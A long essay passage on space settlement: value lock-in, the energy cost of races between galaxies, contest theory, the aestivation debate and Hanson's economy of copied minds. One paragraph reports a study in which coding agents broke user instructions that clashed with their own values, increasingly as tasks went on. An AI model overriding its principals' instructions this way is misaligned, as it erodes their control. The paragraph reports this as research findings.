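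Keeping the file intact looks easy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost all human work, would make it possible to preserve detailed goals for millions or even trillions of years. In an online discussion of the paper, Lukas Finnveden calculated what it would take to protect a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years. He assumed ordinary computer memory has an error rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, which gives a single bit a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving that long unchanged. If the computer stores three copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value every day, the petabyte would still pick up about a million errors. With five copies, the whole petabyte has a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving. Finnveden also allowed for accidents by keeping the five copies at each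 of five separate sites, for a total of 25 petabytes.

The economist Philip Trammell asked whether a civilization that gave 96 per cent of its storage to spare copies would fall behind its rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files would need so many copies. He also suspected that random errors would more often split a civilization into squabbling factions than change its values unnoticed. If so, locusts would have nearly as much reason as anyone else to prevent errors. This weakens one of Carlsmith's arguments, that settlers who don't mind their values drifting could save the resources needed to prevent it. But the calculation assumes a working civilization that supplies power and replaces worn-out hardware, and a probe between galaxies would have to do both itself.

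An AI's aims can change even if its files are preserved perfectly. The computer engineer Wei Dai described a civilization devoted to pleasure in which an AI finds what seems to be a more efficient way of producing it. The argument for the new design convinces the AI only because of a flaw in its reasoning, and the design produces something other than pleasure. Extra copies of the AI don't help if they all share the flaw. Finnveden suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many different minds review it. A civilization could also forbid all its AIs to do anything resembling philosophy, but he thought this was a bad idea. Forethought proposes reloading the original AI from time to time to check its successors, as if Americans could bring back James Madison to interpret the Constitution. A probe could carry a copy of the original AI for this purpose, though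 it would need a way to ensure that later versions kept listening to it.

Current AI systems are a mixed precedent. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models that write software, giving them instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy. The models readily broke instructions that opposed their strongly held values, and tended to do so more often as a task went on and they met more arguments for those values. They were much better at resisting pressure against those values, although one model drifted away from privacy too. If future minds were similar, an instruction added to a probe's database would be less secure than a value instilled by training. This is weak evidence about copies of a finished mind, because the drift occurred within single tasks and the researchers were not confident about its cause.

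Some people would not want such constancy even if it were possible. One reader of Shulman's post found it bizarre to dictate values to beings billions of years in the future, because they would know better what they wanted. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) raises a related concern about the near future. It models how a population's norms change when people use AI heavily, and warns that AI which does not adapt could lock in existing values. A probe that waits for later orders partly avoids this problem, because only its obedience has to stay fixed.

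### Competition that nobody chose

Assadi treats Shulman's strategy as one way to escape what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example of such competition is the spread of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than hunter-gatherers, but the same land fed more of them, so they tended to win fights over land.

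Assadi names three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong cooperation among many powers, and a strong advantage for defenders. He argues that without any of them it is hard to see how people could choose their future. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least the chance that all three fail. Someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the others have failed, should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5 per cent or more, before allowing for extinction or an AI takeover.

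Shulman's strategy relies on defence. Settlers compete until they are safe and then live as they like. The Andaman islanders were similarly able to go on hunting and gathering because the sea kept farmers away. The expansion of space may eventually protect settlers in the same way, because in tens of billions of years groups of galaxies will lose all contact with one another. But Assadi adds that people might also have to consume less now for benefits in the far future, and he is unsure that they would. Machines could do most of the waiting, but someone would still have to build and launch them.

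Competition also need not destroy everything else that people value. In a December 2025 talk, Beren Millidge argued that kindness and fairness evolved under fierce competition because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*). He expected such values to emerge where agents have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly, remember one another's conduct and can communicate easily. A crowded economy of AIs might meet those conditions, but settlers racing apart at close to the speed of light mostly would not.

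Even if Eudaimonian aims last, matching the Locusts could use up a lot of resources. In his talk, Carlsmith questions the "strategy-stealing assumption", the AI researcher Paul Christiano's term for the idea that people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do and so have no built-in disadvantage. Carlsmith imagines Locusts that burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Rivals who wanted galaxies for some other purpose could agree to stop doing this, but Locusts would refuse because they want to burn things. A steady 1 per cent advantage would confine the Eudaimonians to a sphere about 500 light-years in radius, so they would have to burn galaxies too until the race was nearly over. However, a ship already at 99.5 per cent of light speed can never go 1 per cent faster, however much it burns. If ships can get that close to light speed without using many resources,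 burning more would gain the Locusts little except shorter stops between flights.

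## How much energy a race between galaxies would use

Whether racing settlers would have any reason to burn galaxies depends partly on how much energy a fast ship needs. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute calculated that launching ships from the solar system to every reachable galaxy would take at most six hours of the Sun's output. They wanted to show that the absence of aliens is even stranger than it looks, not to propose such a launch. Millions of other galaxies are close enough that ships from them could have reached us by now.

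Each of their craft carries a self-reproducing machine that weighs 30 grams. Such a small machine seems plausible because the smallest acorns weigh about a gram and grow into trees, and a few grams could store all the data the machine would need. Nearly everything else on board is the rocket that stops the craft at its destination. Fixed guns or lasers at home launch the craft.

| Rocket used for stopping | Launch speed | Mass of each craft | Galaxies within range | Craft per galaxy | Sun's output needed |
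|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

(These totals are lower than Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies partly because they include only bright ones.)

The power comes from a swarm of mirrors around the Sun, built from the planet Mercury. One square kilometre of solar panels powers the first digging, and the first mirrors then power more. Each batch of mirrors takes five years to build and put in place, but the whole planet is used up in 31 years, most of it in the last four. If the machines had to weigh 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, launching them would take between about 750 and 11,400 years of sunlight, and even the higher figure is only about a millionth of the Sun's lifetime.

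Dust is a weak point in this plan. At 99 per cent of light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg expected about one craft in 31 to survive the longest trip. The survival rate falls exponentially as dust increases, so ten times as much dust would leave one survivor in 31¹⁰, or roughly one in 800 trillion. Sending that many antimatter craft to every galaxy would take roughly five billion years of sunlight instead of a couple of hours. Shields or slower ships would help, but they conceded that with ten times as much large dust it would be hard to get beyond our small group of galaxies.

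They also argued against Hanson that a colony might be only two launches removed from home, too few for selection to change it much. But their energy budget is for settlers without competitors, so it doesn't show how much energy two rivals would use trying to beat each other.

### Ships or fuel

Sandberg took up that question in his 2018 report, *Space races*. Suppose that settlers own a mass R of raw material and can turn matter into energy perfectly. They make a fraction f of it into craft and burn the rest, which releases (1 − f)Rc² of energy. The kinetic energy of a moving craft is (γ − 1) times its mass energy, where γ, the Lorentz factor, is 1 for a craft at rest and grows without limit as it nears the speed of light. The craft together therefore need (γ − 1)fRc². Setting the two amounts equal gives

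γ = 1/f and v = c√(1 − f²)

A settler who burns half the material for energy can accelerate the other half to 87 per cent of light speed. Going faster means burning more of it and launching fewer craft.

| Share of the mass made into craft | γ | Speed | Delay behind a light beam over a billion light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.44c | 1.3 billion years |
| 50% | 2 | 0.87c | 155 million years |
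| 10% | 10 | 0.995c | 5 million years |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99995c | 50,000 years |

The delays do not include the effect of the expansion of space. For a settler with no rivals, the last two rows are nearly the same, because hardly any galaxies move out of reach in 5 million years. But if two rivals start from the same place, the one with γ = 100 arrives almost 5 million years before the one with γ = 10 and takes everything.

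Settlers who want to claim the whole reachable universe as early as possible can use less energy to reach the nearer galaxies. Sandberg's plan times every craft to arrive at the same time, so only those with the farthest to go travel at nearly light speed. Craft then make up 27 per cent of the mass, and fuel the other 73 per cent. Even so, one solar system would be enough to send about 54,000 tonnes of craft to each of 10²² stars. (The report gives a figure ten times lower, but its formula yields 54,000.) This assumes that settlers can convert the Sun's entire mass into energy, which would release more than a thousand times as much as the Sun will radiate in its whole life.

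### What limits the speed

To stop at its destination using a perfect rocket, whose exhaust is pure light, a craft must set out with 3.7 times the mass it will land if γ is 2, and almost 20 times if γ is 10. Real rockets would need much more mass. According to Armstrong and Sandberg, a fusion rocket that lands 30 grams weighs 13.6 tonnes at the start if it flies at 80 per cent of light speed, and more than a billion tonnes if it flies at 99 per cent. A craft might brake without fuel against a galaxy's magnetic field, or let the expansion of space slow it down on a very long trip, though relying on expansion makes it arrive later.

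Heavier craft are more likely to survive collisions with dust. *Space races* sets a generous upper limit on what a craft can withstand by assuming that it survives any collision with less energy than it would take to break every chemical bond in it. For diamond that is 66 megajoules per kilogram. A grain of 2.5 micrograms would then destroy any craft lighter than about 3.4 kilograms at γ = 2, and any craft lighter than about 31 kilograms at γ = 10. If settlers cannot launch craft heavy enough to survive the most damaging grains, they have to send many small ones and hope that some miss them. Sandberg found that either a few craft are enough or the number needed is enormous, with few cases in between.

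The thin gas between the stars would also heat the craft, because at these speeds it strikes as a beam of protons. At γ = 2 the beam delivers 46 kilowatts per square metre, more than thirty times the strength of sunlight at the Earth. A metre-wide cube would reach the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12, while a rod one metre long with a cross-section of one square centimetre would reach it at 96. The gas between galaxies is much thinner, so heating is worst near the start and end of the trip.

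Nobody knows the maximum practical speed, but its exact value may not matter much to the total energy used. Sandberg considered a γ of 100 million, at which even the faint microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang becomes dangerous. One solar system can supply enough energy to launch the craft at γ = 2. Launching the same craft at γ = 100 million takes about 100 million times as much energy, which would require at most 100 million solar systems, or less than a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way.

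### Gathering fuel first

A group racing to a distant star may arrive sooner if it first gathers resources from nearby stars. Sandberg imagined two groups racing to a destination 200 light-years away. The first group has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources, launches at once at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. The second group can reach only 0.55c with what it has and would take 361 years. If it first spreads to neighbouring stars and pools their resources, it can travel much faster and arrive after 214 years.

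The second group wins because the volume it controls grows with the cube of time. With 0.004 solar systems of material in each cubic light-year, it collects about one solar system in 7 years and almost three in 10. If it gathers for less than 7 years, it is still too slow. After 40 years it has waited too long, since the trip takes 200 years even at the speed of light. Sandberg noted that the first group made a serious mistake, because it could have claimed the nearby stars itself.

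The example also assumes that new territory is useful immediately. Armstrong and Sandberg had estimated that it would take about 40 years to start using a new system. A delay that long would make the second group lose this race, though it would hardly matter over 2 million light-years. Over a billion light-years, it is worth waiting a year to go just one part in a billion faster.

Stops along the way also help because a coasting craft loses speed relative to the galaxies around it as space expands. A craft launched at half the speed of light can never get farther than about 4 billion light-years. If it stops every billion years to refuel and return to full speed, it can reach 7.5 billion light-years, which multiplies the volume within reach by more than six. Very fast craft gain less from stopping.

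*Space races* concludes that the energy spent on speed is very small compared with what the settlers can reach. Sandberg allowed for two exceptions. If the trip is so dangerous that almost nothing survives it, settlers may have to send vast numbers of craft. They may also do so when both sides have hit the speed limit. Neither side can then win by going faster, but each additional craft is another "lottery ticket", a chance for its side to get through first, and there is no obvious point at which to stop sending more.

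He thought expansion could still do harm even if it took little energy. Groups far enough apart cannot enforce agreements, so bad rules at the start, or none, could lead to major waste later. Conflict might be especially wasteful if, as Sandberg and two colleagues had argued, the same energy can do up to 10³⁰ times as much for owners who wait. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he suggested that people might want to settle some things for all their descendants while they are still close enough to coordinate.

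### Wei Dai's two galaxies

An online exchange between Wei Dai and several others was about much the same point as the lottery tickets. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that settlers could send an enormous number of probes at almost top speed with a tiny fraction of their resources, so using more would gain them nothing. Wei Dai agreed that extra speed soon stops being worth much, but thought that a rival could still get ahead by sending more ships, including warships.

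Ord once thought Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlers would waste most of the galaxy's resources. After looking into it, he lowered the probability to about 30 per cent. He doubted that racing for speed would use up much, because the gains from extra speed shrink, faster ships need more shielding, and it is hard to consume a star's energy quickly. He thought settlers trying to outnumber each other at each new system might still be very wasteful, but saw no strong argument either way.

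Wei Dai illustrated his intuition with a small game. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each chooses how much of its half to burn on the competition, and the second galaxy is divided in proportion to what they burn. If player A burns a and player B burns b, A ends up with

0.5 − a + a/(a + b)

A should keep burning until one more unit wins exactly one unit of the new galaxy, which happens when b/(a + b)² = 1. The players are identical, so a = b and each burns 0.25. They split the new galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to split it without burning anything, they would have had 1 each. The race uses up a quarter of the two galaxies and gives neither player an advantage over the other. But neither could safely have stayed out, because a single ship takes the whole galaxy if the rival sends none.

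Economists call games like this contests. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, sets them against the part of economics in which property rights are well defined and people trade voluntarily. In the standard version, each player's share depends on its spending raised to a power r, so A gets aʳ/(aʳ + bʳ) of the prize. This r measures how much extra effort helps. If r is 0, everyone gets the same share whatever they spend. If r is very large, the biggest spender takes almost everything. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) states what each player expects to gain, from which it follows that n equal rivals for a prize worth V spend a total of

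rV(n − 1)/n

The formula holds if r is no greater than n/(n − 1) and the rivals have enough resources for the spending it predicts. Wei Dai's game has r = 1, V = 1 and n = 2, so total spending is half a galaxy. Suppose instead that n rivals share the first galaxy equally and compete for the second.

| r | Two rivals | Ten rivals | Very many rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 22.5% | 25% |
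| 1 | 25% | 45% | 50% |

The percentages are the share of both galaxies that the rivals burn. With r = 0.1, the two-player loss is a tenth of what Wei Dai found. With r = 2, two players would spend as much as the prize is worth. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, showed that rivals who choose their best strategies never spend more, on average, than the prize is worth, however large r is.

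Rivals waste less when they start with unequal resources. If one player starts with 0.9 of the first galaxy and the other with 0.1, the poorer player burns its whole share and the richer burns about 0.22 of the galaxy. The loss is then 16 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for equal rivals. A forum essay, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, suggests how one side could get that far ahead before anyone leaves for the stars. A swarm of solar collectors can power the building of more collectors, so the essay estimates that someone who started four years late might have to invest 80 times as much as the leader originally did to catch up. According to the essay, a race for the galaxy is a failure that happens only if nobody has gained control of the Earth or the Sun first.

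### One contest or many

Rivals can burn only the resources they already have. If they launched directly from their home galaxy at four billion others, they could burn every star at home and still lose less than a billionth of the total. They would lose a large share only if they competed over many rounds, using the resources won in each round to fuel the next.

The losses could then exceed those in Wei Dai's game. Suppose that r stays at 1, that two rivals treat each new galaxy as a separate contest, and that they always have enough energy to compete. Together they would use up, in the long run, half the energy of all the galaxies they gain. Many rivals would use up nearly all of it, or about 10 per cent if r were 0.1.

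Another participant in the exchange gave a reason to doubt that settlers would burn so much. Fuel takes time to collect, and the frontier may be far away by the time settlers in the middle have slowed down and begun harvesting. Wei Dai answered that settlers might be unable to compete over more than perhaps ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, and that they might use small black holes to turn stars into energy quickly. Colonies in the middle would then have plenty of new targets within range, so expansion would again involve something like the many generations in Hanson's model.

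Economic theory doesn't settle how far the losses would build up. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that total spending in a contest of many battles stays below the value of the prize. Its upper limit on spending approaches that value as the shortest possible contest gets longer, but actual spending might be well below the limit.

### What decides r

Wei Dai and Greenblatt therefore disagree mostly about r. Greenblatt expects extra spending to gain settlers very little, whereas in Wei Dai's game it always wins more territory. Each could be right about a different kind of spending.

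How much extra fuel helps depends on speed. Below the speed ceiling, two groups that start together are in something like an auction, because a slightly faster ship wins any star both are heading for, so r is very large. Once both groups reach the ceiling, more fuel gains them nothing and r drops to zero. The auction can therefore use up only the fuel needed to reach the ceiling, which Sandberg's figures suggest is a small part of a galaxy.

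Sending extra ships fits Wei Dai's game better. If every ship has the same chance of arriving first, a side that sends three quarters of them wins three quarters of the time, which is the case r = 1. But there are reasons to expect a lower r as the fleets grow. With a million ships on each side, both would probably have one arrive close to the earliest possible moment, and the side that landed an hour late could still share the star by settling another planet. Ships on the same route also share its dangers, so a thick band of dust might destroy them all.

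War could push r back up. If larger fleets usually destroy smaller ones, using slightly more resources than a rival may win the whole system, and rivals could use up most of its value fighting over it. *Space races* rules this out by assuming that nobody can take a place that someone else has claimed. Sandberg's reason is that owners who can turn matter into energy can destroy their resources before an invader gets them, so the invader would use resources on the trip and gain nothing. This should deter anyone who wants the resources, but not an invader who only wants the owners gone. If the threat fails, carrying it out destroys the resources the owners were protecting.

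Strong defences don't necessarily keep the race's energy use low. They discourage attacks on settled systems, but they also make it more valuable to arrive first, because the winner can expect to keep the place. That gives rivals more reason to send extra ships to improve their chances. The race would use the least energy if defences were strong and extra ships could do little to bring forward the first arrival.

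### Rivals from other civilizations

Settlers from Earth might also have to compete with aliens. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) models civilizations that appear at random and spread outwards like bubbles in a boiling liquid. One cause of expansion that Olson considers is an accident in which an AI with a crude goal improves itself and finds no reason to stop at the edge of its galaxy. In his scenarios, expanding civilizations turn between 1 and 5 per cent of the matter in the universe into radiation. The upper figure is about a third of all ordinary matter, since most matter is dark matter, which he assumes they can't use. But Olson chose these percentages as inputs to represent the energy that civilizations consume for their own purposes, so they aren't estimates of how much energy a race would use.

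Hanson and colleagues assumed that expanding civilizations stop when they meet. If so, settlers gain little by aiming at galaxies that someone else will probably reach first. Sandberg worked out that they should concentrate on distances close to the typical spacing between civilizations, where most of the unclaimed resources would be. If civilizations are rare enough, the expansion of space keeps them from ever meeting. Ivliev points out that machines may have spread quietly, so an empty-looking sky doesn't prove that civilizations are rare.

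Distant rivals have much less reason to burn fuel for speed than neighbours do. If two civilizations set out from Earth at the same time, one at 99 per cent of light speed and the other at 99.9, the faster one would arrive everywhere first and take everything. If they started a billion light-years apart instead, they would meet only about 2 million light-years from the midpoint, ignoring the expansion of space, so the faster one would gain roughly the distance from Earth to the Andromeda galaxy.

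## Whether energy used early is wasted

A race that used little energy could still be costly if energy will be worth far more in the future than it is now. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argued that a civilization could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same energy if it waited for the universe to cool. If they are right, settlers who live off their stars today throw away almost everything those stars could have given them. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that a careful civilization could start at once and lose nothing. (Charles Bennett, of IBM, is a pioneer of the physics of computing.)

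### The cost of erasing a bit

A bit of computer memory can be 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. Entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, depends on the number of possible states, and by the second law of thermodynamics the total never falls. The disorder that leaves the memory therefore has to go somewhere else. If it goes into surroundings at temperature T, it takes heat with it, and the energy needed to erase one bit is at least

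E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The physicist Rolf Landauer published this limit in 1961.

Computers can avoid most erasures. When an ordinary AND gate outputs 0, nobody can tell from the output which of its inputs were 0, so the gate has lost information. But a gate that swaps two inputs whenever a third is 1 can run backwards, and such gates can do any calculation if the computer has room for some extra bits. In principle, these gates need no energy. Correcting errors does take energy, however. A cosmic ray may flip a bit, and after correcting it the computer has to erase the record of the error. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Sandberg said that error correction would probably be the largest use of energy in the long run.

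The sky is usually the coldest large place to put waste heat. Radiation left over from the Big Bang fills space at about 3 kelvin, and it cools as space expands. At the rate Sandberg and his co-authors assumed, its temperature halves about every 10 billion years. The temperature stops falling at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, because a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating also has faint radiation that never cools. They estimate that this will happen in about 1.4 trillion years, although their formula gives about 1 trillion.

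| Temperature of the sky | When | Least energy to erase a bit | Bits per joule | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 K | now | 2.9 × 10⁻²³ J | 3.5 × 10²² | none |
| 10⁻⁸ K | in 270 billion years | 9.6 × 10⁻³² J | 1.0 × 10³¹ | 300 million times |
| 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K | in about a trillion years | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 3.9 × 10⁵² | 10³⁰ times |

If each unit of energy could power 10³⁰ times more computing in the far future than it can today, the energy in the Earth's mass could power more computing then than the observable universe could now.

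Nobody is likely to get the full gain. A civilization the size of a supercluster working at close to the final temperature would have to pause for 100 quadrillion years after each erasure while the heat escaped. Sandberg and colleagues thought a more realistic civilization would work at about 10⁻⁸ kelvin. Below that temperature, most errors come from quantum tunnelling, which cooling does not prevent. Working at 10⁻⁸ kelvin reduces the gain to a factor of 300 million, but anyone who used all their energy now would still get less than a millionth of one per cent of what was possible.

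### Sleeping through the summer

To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season, as some snails and frogs do. Sandberg and his co-authors suggested that the sky looks empty because older civilizations are aestivating. In their account, these civilizations have spread out, claimed their territory and left machines to guard it while they wait for the universe to cool.

Waiting would take great discipline. The hypothesis assumes that each civilization has solved its coordination problems and acts more or less as a singleton, and that it can hold its territory against outsiders. Settlers in an uncontrolled race have neither advantage. A settler who slept for 270 billion years while rivals stayed awake might have no stars left to use. Uncontrolled settlers would therefore probably use their energy early even if everyone knew it was a mistake, so it matters how large the mistake would be.

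### Where else the heat can go

Bennett and colleagues accepted Landauer's limit but objected to an unstated assumption that the disorder from erased bits can go only into the sky. The universe is full of things far from their most disordered state, and any of them can take in more disorder.

Suppose a civilization owns two blocks of matter, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100, and each takes 1 joule to warm by 1 kelvin. Heat flowing from the hot block to the cool one can drive an engine, which can power a machine that erases bits and puts its waste heat into the cool block. The process stops when both blocks reach 250 kelvin, by which point the machine can have erased up to 4.7 × 10²² bits. Together the blocks still contain as much energy as at the start, and the temperature of the sky has no effect on the number of bits erased.

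The civilization has used up negentropy, which is the difference between how disordered the blocks were and how disordered they could become with the same energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature outside. The blocks are also still warm, so the civilization can wait for a colder sky and use that warmth too. Applying the formulas in the paper to the two blocks gives these totals:

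| What the civilization does | Bits erased now | Bits erased once the sky is coldest |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the blocks alone until then | 0 | 2 × 10⁵⁵ |
| Evens out the blocks now and keeps the heat in | 4.7 × 10²² | 2 × 10⁵⁵ |
| Lets the blocks cool with the sky, using every difference at once | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | almost none |

A civilization that evens out the blocks now ends up with exactly the same total as one that waits, so computing early doesn't reduce the total as long as the heat stays in. Releasing the heat into today's sky forfeits the gain from waiting, and Bennett and colleagues compared releasing it to eating the seed corn.

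Venting heat is also tempting because, in this example, it gets a civilization about 350 times as much computing now as only evening out the blocks' temperatures. Bennett and colleagues proposed getting this benefit without the loss by building a large insulated box, trapping some of today's cold background radiation inside and using that to absorb the heat, which would then stay available for later. But radiation at 3 kelvin holds very little heat. To absorb the roughly 500 joules from the two blocks while warming by only a tenth, the box would have to be about 260 kilometres on each side. Larger boxes need less wall per unit of heat stored, so the idea is more plausible for a civilization with whole solar systems to build from than for one with little time.

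Some heat sinks already exist. Sandberg and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that the largest black holes are far colder than the sky, and that one of a billion solar masses will stay colder for about another 520 billion years.

In the model used by Bennett and colleagues, a civilization benefits from waiting only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach, stopped that matter from leaking heat, and used up every difference within it that could do work. Until then it has a reason to keep expanding, because even cold, inert matter can serve as walls for more boxes. This makes the race for galaxies worse, because a civilization that hopes to compute in the far future has as much reason to reach each galaxy first as one that uses up resources as it spreads.

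When a civilization computes may matter less than how fast it computes. Running a computer at a finite rate creates a kind of friction, which uses up negentropy. The amount used per step is inversely proportional to the time each step takes, so a computer running at half speed uses half as much per step. In the blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson concluded that aliens might want to run slowly but should start as soon as possible. He added that they would need to stay fairly active anyway to watch for attacks.

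Bennett and his co-authors' model leaves out the thinning of the background radiation and the size of atoms, and they were unsure whether waiting would ever be beneficial in a more realistic one. They warned that if the radiation within reach can absorb only a limited amount of heat, both sides' conclusions may be wrong.

### Sandberg's side of the argument

Sandberg told Bennett and colleagues that they had summarized his argument fairly, but they noted that he and his two co-authors had not endorsed their model. Sandberg and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply. Sandberg and Hanson had already argued about the same point in a 2014 mailing-list thread, *for the fermi paradox fans*. Sandberg asked how anyone could reversibly dump a bit into the background radiation, since nobody can reverse the process and recover the bit. He agreed that a computer could swap an unwanted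 bit for a zero in a clean memory, but said the disorder would remain inside the system. He suspected that preparing clean memory takes more energy now than it will when the universe is colder.

Hanson answered that any store of negentropy works like a big memory full of zeros. He thought that huge black holes could usually hold the most entropy, and that they take a long time to build and exploit. On his view too, much of the negentropy might be used late, though not because anyone was waiting for the universe to cool.

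Sandberg's suspicion that early use is wasteful is right for anyone who has to create negentropy by using energy to shed entropy into a sky that is still warm. Settlers arriving at a new star mostly don't have to do this, because the star is already hot, dense and full of unburned fuel. Bennett and colleagues therefore seem to be right that early use need not be wasteful. But the civilization they describe loses no heat that it could have kept, and settlers racing their neighbours to the next star are unlikely to be that careful.

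### Which losses are permanent

A star gives off light whether or not anyone collects it, so settlers who surround it with collectors take nothing from the future by using that light, even if they waste all of it. The same reasoning applies to the launch that Armstrong and Sandberg estimated would take six hours of sunlight, but not to the planet dismantled to build the mirrors.

How much a civilization loses by not capturing starlight depends on how else it can get energy from a star. Sandberg and colleagues calculated that a typical star radiates only about 0.07 per cent of its mass over its lifetime. Fusing all its hydrogen would release about 0.7 per cent, so for a civilization limited to fusion, the escaping light is about a tenth of the available energy. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that matter spiralling into a rapidly spinning black hole can release almost 40 per cent of its mass as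 energy. For a civilization that can use black holes this way, the starlight Bostrom was concerned about losing is less than a five-hundredth of the energy it could still get from the star's remaining mass.

Sandberg and his co-authors used this small figure to explain why sleeping aliens would let their stars shine. In an online discussion of the paper, also titled *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, one reader thought this contradicted the idea that the aliens would stop younger civilizations from using resources, since a neighbour does no harm by collecting light that isn't worth saving. Another reader objected that collecting starlight now need not reduce the computing anyone can do later, so even patient aliens should want to do it.

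Turning the star itself into energy is different, because settlers cannot recover matter that they convert into light to push their ships or throw out as rocket exhaust. They also cannot recover ships that dust destroys on the way. The word "burning" fits this kind of use, whether or not the energy would have been worth more later, because no civilization can use a given store of negentropy twice.

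The gain from waiting does not increase the share of the future that such a race destroys. If settlers burn a thousandth of a galaxy's matter, their descendants can do roughly a thousandth less with the galaxy, whether each remaining joule is worth the same as today or 10³⁰ times as much. Sandberg's settlement report suggests that racing for speed would use less than a thousandth. How the settlers use the rest of the galaxy could matter far more. Even if the race used almost none of the galaxy's matter, they could lose nearly all of the gain from waiting by then running everything as fast as they can and letting the heat escape into a 3-kelvin sky.

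Some resources are lost if nobody acts. About 2.5 per cent of the matter that goes into new stars ends up in black holes, where nobody can build with it, though its energy may still be usable. Sandberg and colleagues estimated that a civilization could prevent this by adding about a hundred-thousandth of a solar mass of dust to a galaxy's gas clouds each year, so that they break up into smaller stars. By doing this, early settlers would save far more matter than the stars lose by shining.

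Other attempts to save resources would use up more than they saved. Colliding galaxies fling gas and stars into empty space, but steering one galaxy out of another's way could use up practically all of its ordinary matter if dark matter cannot serve as fuel. A civilization could also try to haul distant matter home before the expansion of space put it out of reach, but Sandberg and his co-authors calculated that even in an ideal case only 7.7 per cent of the reachable mass would be left after the journey. Settlers could instead use the matter where it is.

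## An economy of copied human minds

Competition at Hanson's frontier favours settlers who multiply quickly and pass on their habits reliably. Emulations of human minds could do both without leaving Earth. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), published four years before his paper on settling the stars, worked out what would happen to pay and values if people could copy a worker as easily as a file. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for "emulation") developed the argument at length.

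Hanson expected computers to match the brain's processing power well before anyone could write software as capable as a person. In the meantime, neuroscientists might learn how each small part of a brain responds to its neighbours. They could then scan a whole brain and run a model of it on a computer without understanding how the brain works as a whole, much as programmers can move old software to a new machine without understanding it.

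### Copying until the wage falls

Hanson's example was an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether or not she is copied. She might agree to a copy if someone else paid for it and the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow the price of its hardware and repay it from its wages. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until lawyers' pay falls to the lowest level she would accept. In Hanson's argument, only a few emulations need to think this way, as long as there are enough of them that they can't band together to keep pay up. Other lawyers must then match the new rate or leave the trade, and a large share of all contract lawyers could be copies of one woman.

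Suppose that 1,000 human lawyers earn $50 an hour, and that running an emulation costs $5 an hour in hardware and power. As long as the wage is above $5, somebody can profit from another copy, so the copying continues until the wage is $5. The number of copies depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more labour employers buy when it gets cheaper. If the elasticity is one, employers spend the same total amount whatever the wage. They were spending $50,000 an hour on 1,000 lawyers, so at $5 they hire 10,000. More generally, employment grows by a factor of

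(old wage / new wage)^elasticity

| Elasticity of demand | Lawyers employed | Wage | Total paid per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,200 | $5 | $16,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | $5 | $50,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | $5 | $500,000 |

The wage is $5 an hour in every row, so even very high demand for legal advice would not protect lawyers' pay. A human who worked 2,000 hours a year at that rate would earn $10,000, too little to cover food, rent and medical care in most rich countries. The wage could fall much lower. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), a debate with the bioethicist James Hughes, Hanson supposed that hardware might cost an emulation a dollar a year.

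Pay would fall in some jobs before others. Hanson thought janitors would be safe for longer than programmers, because early emulations would lack good bodies. A family of copies that had spent heavily on training might also limit its own numbers and charge more, as software companies do. But human workers could not escape falling pay for long by changing trades, because wherever pay exceeded the cost of hardware and retraining, someone would have a reason to make copies and teach them the job.

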